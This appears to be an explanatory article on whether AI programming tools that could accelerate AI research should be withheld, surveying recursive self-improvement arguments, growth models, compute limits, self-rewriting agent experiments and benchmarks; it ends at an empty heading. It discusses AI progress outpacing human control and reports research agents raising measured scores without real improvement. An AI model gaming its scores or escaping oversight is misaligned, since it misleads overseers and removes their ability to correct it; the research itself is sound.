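# Whether AI programming tools that could speed up AI research should be withheld

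## The tools, the worry and what can be withheld

An AI programming tool is an AI system that writes, tests or improves software. Programmers use such tools for everything from web pages to banking systems, and engineers use them to build AI systems, which are also software. A tool that speeds up programming may therefore also speed up AI research, meaning the work on ideas, code, experiments and training that makes AI systems more capable or efficient. Some researchers fear a cycle in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, until the technology advances faster than people can make it safe. On that view, the developer of a strong programming tool may have reason to withhold some or all of it from the public. Others doubt that this cycle would happen, or that secrecy would do much to stop it.

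### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools complete code. The version of GitHub Copilot that the software-hosting company GitHub launched in 2021 suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The programmer could accept or ignore the suggestion, and a person had to run the code.

Agents let a language model, an AI system that produces text and code, carry out a whole task step by step. The model can open a file, edit it, run the program, read the error message and try again. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, works this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. It also reproduced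 the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two or three days.

Another kind of program searches for better algorithms by generating variants and testing them. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each variant, and the best variants become the starting point for the next round. The method needs a score that a computer can calculate, such as running time, so it is of little use where nobody can say in advance what would count as better. Anthropic runs a small version of this loop on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system, then repeatedly rewrites and times the code to make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks.

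Finally, some agents rewrite their own code. An early example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to find solutions, and some of those rules were for changing rules. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses it in a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. By his account, EURISKO improved some of its rules for changing rules, and the new ones worked noticeably better and produced a few more improvements before progress stalled.

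Part of a present-day agent is an ordinary program, often called the scaffold, which passes text to the model and executes what comes back. The agent can edit this code in minutes. But most of the agent's ability comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and improving those usually takes data, experiments and a great deal of computing power.

### The worry in its first forms

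In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit that condition, even though it contains the whole problem of safety. Good nevertheless favoured building an ultraintelligent machine early, and wrote in the same paper that human survival depended on it.

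Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, so it doesn't apply to a tool that is merely good at programming. Yudkowsky's version starts from a less capable machine, an AI that can improve its own source code. In his example in Hanson and Yudkowsky, someone gives an AI what looks like an ordinary programming job, which is to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses X, it can install the replacement and take on the next job with a better memory. Yudkowsky thinks past rates of progress are a poor guide because people have improved their tools and sciences for thousands of years without ever rewriting the neural circuitry that does the improving.

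He illustrates the difference with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total received after *t* years grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *m* is now the rate of return. For a starting sum of 1, the solution is the exponential curve *y* = e^(*mt*). The equations show only what changes when output feeds back into input, and Yudkowsky does not believe that equations like these can describe a self-improving AI.

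Yudkowsky acknowledges that feedback alone does not produce an explosion. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into efficient machine instructions, can rewrite itself, but it gets one boost in speed, perhaps 50%, and never improves again. He predicted that self-improvement would either level off like this or go "FOOM", a jump in capability over weeks or hours, because anything in between would need just the right rate of diminishing returns.

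Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question by comparing AI to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, and the reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of only 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Similarly, an AI's progress would die away if each improvement led to less than one further improvement of the same size, and would explode if each led to well over one. Enrico Fermi could calculate in advance when his reactor's *k* would pass 1, but Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands the design of minds well enough to do the same for AI.

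Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that speed could be dangerous in itself, because the first AI with human-like ability at AI research might far surpass people before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures.

Hanson mainly doubted that a single project could pull so far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a developer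 who keeps a tool secret also slows its improvement.

### Three claims

Recursive self-improvement usually means a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Companies disagree about where it begins. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others mean AI that does the job entirely on its own. Someone who announces that it is near may therefore mean that AI assists AI research, that the assistance grows as AI improves, or that the process sustains itself without people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss AI-assisted research, feedback loops and recursive self-improvement under separate headings, and warn in general that evidence for one step does not automatically support a whole pathway.

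Few dispute that AI assists AI research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

There is also good evidence that the assistance has grown. Around 2023, Anthropic's employees copied short snippets out of a chatbot. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. But more help does not mean proportionally faster research. Once Claude produced code in bulk, human review became the new bottleneck.

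No company has shown a process that sustains itself without people. Anthropic writes that it is "not there yet" and that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Agents tackled research questions from papers that human scientists had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, and the scientists graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. This shows a limit of the models tested, but it is weaker evidence about their successors. Anthropic thinks research judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

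The case for withholding a tool depends on what role AI is claimed to play in AI research. If AI merely assists, releasing the tool speeds up research by a limited amount, which the developer can weigh against the tool's benefits. If the assistance grows with each generation, the release also makes later tools arrive sooner. People risk losing control of later decisions only if the process runs without them, and an early mistake might then be impossible to correct.

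### What can be withheld, and who decides

Two terms from older debates about dangerous knowledge recur in this one. One is "information hazard", which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is an obvious example. Bostrom sorts these hazards into many types but does not weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether it should be kept secret.

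Dual-use research produces results that can be used for good or harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help both vaccine makers and someone who wants a weapon. Programming tools raise the same difficulty, because an agent that runs experiments to make models more capable can usually also run experiments to make them safer.

A developer who wants to hold something back can choose among several things:

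- The idea behind the tool. Sometimes it is enough for others to learn that a thing is possible, as Bostrom observes of the nuclear bomb.
- The paper, which explains the method in enough detail for another group to repeat it.
- The code, including the scaffold that turns a language model into an agent.
- The model weights. Anyone who has a copy and enough compute can run the model and modify it, and the developer cannot call the copies back.
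- Access to the running tool. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and still decide whether the public, selected customers or only its staff may send requests.
- Some of its uses. The developer might allow work on ordinary business software, for instance, and refuse help with training AI models.
- Evidence of how well the tool works. When the evaluation organization METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, the company redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors develop similar techniques, as Salvaggio reports.

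A company can sell access to a tool while keeping the weights private, or publish a paper without the code. It can also release nothing and keep using the tool itself. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that does this with its main improvements. It uses them to make its own tool developers more productive until it is ready to "take over the world" (a phrase Hanson and Yudkowsky treat with some irony). Such secrecy keeps the tool from outsiders but doesn't prevent any cycle of improvement inside the firm.

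Who decides depends on what is being withheld. An independent developer makes the choice alone, often while uploading the code. A company controls every item on the list for the tools it builds. A conference or journal has a say only over the paper, which its authors can usually post elsewhere. A government can restrict publication or sales by law, or demand to see evidence that a company would rather keep private. ABC News reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said publicly in September 2026 that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

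By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which say so publicly. Anthropic put its share above 80% in May. Some outsiders suspect that such statements are marketing. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the recursive self-improvement "hype train".

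## Whether a better programming tool could speed up its own improvement

AI can write most of a company's code without setting off an intelligence explosion. For a good programming tool to lead to progress that keeps accelerating, five things have to be true:

1. The tool improves software that AI research depends on, such as training code or the tool's own scaffold. Hardly anyone disputes this.
2. These improvements make AI research as a whole more productive. Salvaggio doubts it. He attributes much of the recent progress in coding to a training method that rewards answers a computer can check, and he sees no reason to expect the same progress in the parts of research that a computer can't check.
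3. The research leads to tools that are better at AI research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, give a reason for doubt: on several benchmarks, agents found superficial ways to speed up code but no new algorithms.
4. The tools get better faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that this is probably not yet the case.
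5. Nothing else that research needs runs short. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine computing power. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, examines how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler gets stuck at the third step, because the faster version is no better at optimizing code than the slower one.

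### The growth model

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to explain how better tools speed up research while harder problems slow it down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software has become twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last.

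Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop any real system long before that. The dividing line between the two outcomes is a factor of two, where the work grows as fast as the workforce and each doubling takes the same time.

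Economists describe the same race with an equation, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI. If *S* is software efficiency and *R* is research effort, then

growth rate of *S* = *k* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, while at lower values the additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

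As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. But if AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β), so it increases over time if *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

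If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, *r* is 1.2, and the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.1 each time efficiency doubles, a rise of about 7%. With λ = 0.4, *r* is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by about 7% per doubling. Both effects are slow. If the first doubling takes six months, growth takes almost four years to become twice as fast at *r* = 1.2, and seven years to become half as fast at *r* = 0.8. Whether *r* is above or below 1 determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but the pace of that change depends on the difference between λ and β. For example, λ = 1.2 and β = 1 also give an *r* of 1.2, but the growth rate would rise by 15% per doubling.

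Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. Forethought considers a case where full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month and *r* is only 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, yet software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. Forethought puts that in the same range as recent yearly progress from software and hardware together. If *r* were 3 instead, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

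*r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because a given set of computers can only do so much. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that accelerating growth in finite systems normally slows and follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI. Forethought gives one reason to think there is plenty of room for improvement first. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while companies were already using close to 10^26 to train their largest AI systems.

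The model also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks can hold up everything else. According to Forethought, researchers freed from 95% of their work could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%, which would help a great deal but only up to a point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements in efficiency, which provide more AI research labour from the same computers, from improvements in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. A programming tool that only gets cheaper to run therefore provides more of the labour that AI can already supply, but doesn't reduce the share of tasks that people have to do.

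### What researchers know about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does the research, because people have been improving software for decades. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Across algorithms in general, for example, the median improvement was 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing one by the other gives an *r* of 4, although Forethought warns that this calculation rests on questionable assumptions. The report also collects more careful estimates by the research group Epoch AI:

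| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess is higher, about 1 to 4, because the historical figures leave out new capabilities and many improvements that developers make after the main training run. Including either could plausibly double *r*.

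*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives more recent estimates for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals is entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and that experiments would be a better way to settle the question.

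Chan and colleagues calculate that at the average of the central values (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after roughly a year and a half. This requires full automation, no shortage of anything else and a constant *r*.

The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though additional researchers are supposed to get in one another's way. Growth in computing power over the same years probably caused some of the progress that the estimate attributes to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that it would bias *r* upwards.

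Other weaknesses could push the estimates either way. Researchers estimate research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, so the answer depends on how broadly they define the field. The estimates also use how efficiently models can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently models can be run. Economists have tested the equation on industries that grow by a few percent a year, so its behaviour at ten or a hundred times that speed is guesswork.

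People who take the possibility seriously still expect less than the most extreme outcomes. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures are guesses informed by a model.

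### When computing power runs short

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which need computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. If compute stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each has a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

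How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. A simple formula for complements is *R* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*), where *R* is research effort, *L* is research labour and *E* is compute for experiments. If *L* and *E* both start at 1, *R* is 1. Raising *L* to 10 while *E* stays at 1 brings *R* to only about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. In this example, full automation would at most double research effort.

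Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case applies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour are substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for frontier experiments growing along with the leading systems, the two are complements. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

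One reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need. Forethought points out that if researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But such experiments may teach little about the far larger systems that would exist by then. And if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, they will not need less computing power, because the same algorithms also let companies train more powerful models. Chan and colleagues therefore regard the matter as open. They note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might get better at making such predictions.

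A related problem is that some algorithms bring big gains only when developers train with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches *T*, and then have no effect until someone builds more data centres.

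Training data might run short as well as compute. According to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, models can partly replace this text by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that work. They can do this less in biology, where tests are slow and expensive. Training runs also take time, and some currently last three months or more, although developers can improve a model between runs.

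### When more researchers do not help

Trammell questions the assumption, shared by most of these models, that a large enough research effort can make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity could not do it in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before they know what to try next. An extra team also adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as another.

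Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, OpenAI could run AI systems doing the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than present ones.

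Whether so many researchers could do useful work at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which is anything that helps divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for managing teams of agents is an example. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion can happen but takes longer. If it only keeps up with ordinary growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

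Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly. But copies tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. To measure how far adding agents helps, he proposes giving larger and larger groups the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and observing when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. A programming tool that coordinates agents well could remove a limit that a tool for writing code faster would run into.

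### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available figures into a test of whether AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or computing power. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The calculation has three parts:

- Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research effort is about 1.
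- Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort. That works out at about 15% per point.

To estimate how much each point has raised productivity, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. When the older model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

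The comparison probably overstates the tools' effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and a gain in engineers' output is not an equal gain in research as a whole. But the threshold depends heavily on the return to research effort. With a return of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 8%, just below the observed 9%. The value of a point also seems to be rising. So the calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but weak evidence about the next few years. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which two of the researchers behind the calculation co-wrote, says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

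Progress might also speed up only temporarily. Suppose a process has two necessary parts, and AI can speed up only one of them. As that part gets faster, the other takes up a growing share of the total time, so further gains matter less. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, optimization can at most double that use. Programming tools are good at optimizing such code, so early successes there are weak evidence of how long the gains will continue.

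Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the extra research productivity that an improvement brings by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, the self-improvement loop sustains itself, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Speed alone cannot show whether this is happening, because a company that spends heavily on staff and computers can advance quickly with a value below 1, and a process with a value slightly above 1 may look ordinary at first.

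Burtsev also shows that companies can form a self-amplifying system together even when none of them is one alone. Suppose that each of two companies turns an improvement into 0.7 of a further improvement of its own and 0.4 of an improvement at the other company. Each company's progress would die away in isolation, but together each round produces 1.1 times as much improvement as the last, so progress accelerates. A developer who tests a tool only inside one organization before deciding whether to release it can therefore miss acceleration that arises between organizations.

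### Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change was worthwhile. Such proofs are rarely practical, so later systems test their changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It judges them on software engineering tasks, on the theory that an agent that writes better software will also be better at rewriting itself. That theory is open to question, because fixing a bug in someone else's program takes different skills from designing a research agent.

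Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested agents on AI research tasks. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent edits code to improve a score until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the program that runs the inner agent. The system grades each rewrite on data that the inner agent never sees, and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far.

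In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs the system accepted two and four rewrites, so the improvement did not depend on a single lucky run.

The accepted changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, and nearly all its attempts descended from one draft. The final version kept several strategies going, and every five steps it tried to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also stopped sending the model the full search history at every step. This made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same budget could pay for more attempts.

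These gains carried over to new tasks, though unevenly. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. An earlier version did better than the final agent on two of the four. On another set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent raised its measured score without a real improvement fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent, even though agents had not been selected for this.

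The inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash throughout and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7, so every improvement was in the scaffold. The outer agent's program also stayed the same, because the researchers used the human-built agent for that role. The main run therefore shows that AI can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

The researchers tested this separately in an "ignition test." They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one, in three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to tell whether that was more than chance. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

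It is also unclear whether the gains had levelled off. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which is too irregular to extrapolate from. But both groups in the ignition test ended near the grade the main run reached, and the new agent made little further progress in its last 30 steps. This would be consistent with a limit on how much a better scaffold can improve the results of an unchanged model.

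Other evidence suggests that agents find shallow improvements more easily than deep ones. Cunningham and Shetty describe how people have repeatedly broken the speed record for training a small language model. One idea, taken from a 2015 image-processing design, cut the training time from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes, and later records built on it. Agents missed such ideas on benchmarks from 2025, but models have improved since. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people did in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

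### Questions to ask of a particular tool

A developer can first ask whether the tool improves the system that makes the improvements. A tool that only builds websites does not. One that rewrites its own scaffold improves part of itself, and experiments so far suggest that this brings real but modest gains. A tool that helps train its underlying model works on the source of most of its ability. To check whether a tool speeds up its own improvement, a developer can use the ignition test, which puts the new version in charge of the next round of improvement, gives it the same budget as the old version, and compares their results over enough runs to rule out luck.

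The developer should next test whether the gain carries over to new tasks, since a higher score on the tasks used to select the changes may only mean that the tool has become good at those tasks. The tests should include some research problems that a computer cannot grade, because Salvaggio and other critics expect progress to stop at such problems.

Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the other tasks slow the work. Where experiments already wait in a queue for computers, a tool that writes them faster mostly makes the queue longer. A tool that gets the same answer from half as many experiments eases the shortage of computing power, even if it writes no more code than other tools. Someone working alone at home may have too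 little compute to train a large model, so a tool improving itself on that person's computer would probably improve only the scaffold, not the model. A company that adopted the same scaffold would not have that limit.

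## Measuring how much a tool speeds up AI research

How much an AI programming tool speeds up a research project depends on how much of the project's time would go into coding without the tool. A researcher who writes code five times faster finishes the whole project less than five times faster, because it also involves choosing a question, waiting for experiments, interpreting results and checking the code, and the tool may do little for any of these.

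### From faster code to faster research

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a first estimate. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and everything else stays the same, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes ten days, three of which go into coding. If a tool makes coding five times faster, those three days shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 7.6 days, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even if coding took no time, the other seven days would remain, limiting the speed-up to about 1.43 times. The tool may also create work. If someone needs an extra day to check the code it wrote, the project takes 8.6 days and the speed-up falls to about 1.16 times.

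The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but when code takes less time to write, researchers write more of it and try ideas that used to be too laborious. Economists often describe this flexibility with a Cobb-Douglas function, which here is output = *C*^*p* · *O*^(1−*p*), where *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work and *p* is the share of time that coding used to take.

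Thomas Kwa applied this function to Anthropic in a July note for METR (2026). The company had reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. If it took 30%, the factor is about 1.9. Amdahl's law gives a lower factor of 1.8 if coding took half the time and became eight times faster.

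Which formula is more accurate depends on how useful the additional code is. Kwa argues that an eightfold increase in code output is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. If every line of code required a fixed amount of other work, and coding had taken half the time, engineers could at most have doubled their output. One reader objected that a team can now test more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

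Faster researchers do not make AI improve at the same rate either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up of researchers that it would require. Her argument has two main steps:

- AI becomes more capable through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, algorithms have to contribute three for the total to rise from two to four. They must therefore improve three times as fast.
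- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas function, and compute doesn't change, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making it three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets a range of about four to nine. She raises this to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but she calls the figure very uncertain. By the same steps, if researchers become four times as productive, algorithms improve twice as fast and overall progress is only 1.5 times faster. A company's staff can therefore report a large productivity gain while its models improve only somewhat faster.

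### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, are cheap to run and make it easy to compare tools. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic reports that this horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

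Such tests run out of difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can solve almost all of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

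A score can also overstate the practical gain. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up the training code of a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against treating the 52x result as a real training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

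In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

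*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests one of these parts, the choice of experiments. The model receives a research problem, designs an experiment, reads the result and designs the next one. The same coding agent carries out the experiments for every model, so a model gains nothing from being better at coding. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

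The benchmark has eight tasks, and the baseline for each is the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing power to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

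Newer models reach a given result with fewer experiments, which matters because computing power for experiments may be what limits research once code is quick and easy to produce. If experiments and labour count equally, as in Cotra's calculation, getting twice as much from each experiment would make progress on algorithms about 1.4 times as fast. The models' final scores improved far more slowly than their efficiency with experiments, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent change in the trend.

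TasteVal also tells the model which problem to work on, and models seem weaker at deciding what is worth working on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

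*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This is somewhat unfair as a test of originality, because a good idea that nobody else had would count against the model.

The choice of test cases can greatly change the result. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher was about to take a detour, and Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers' decisions 64% of the time. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

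### Asking the people who use the tools

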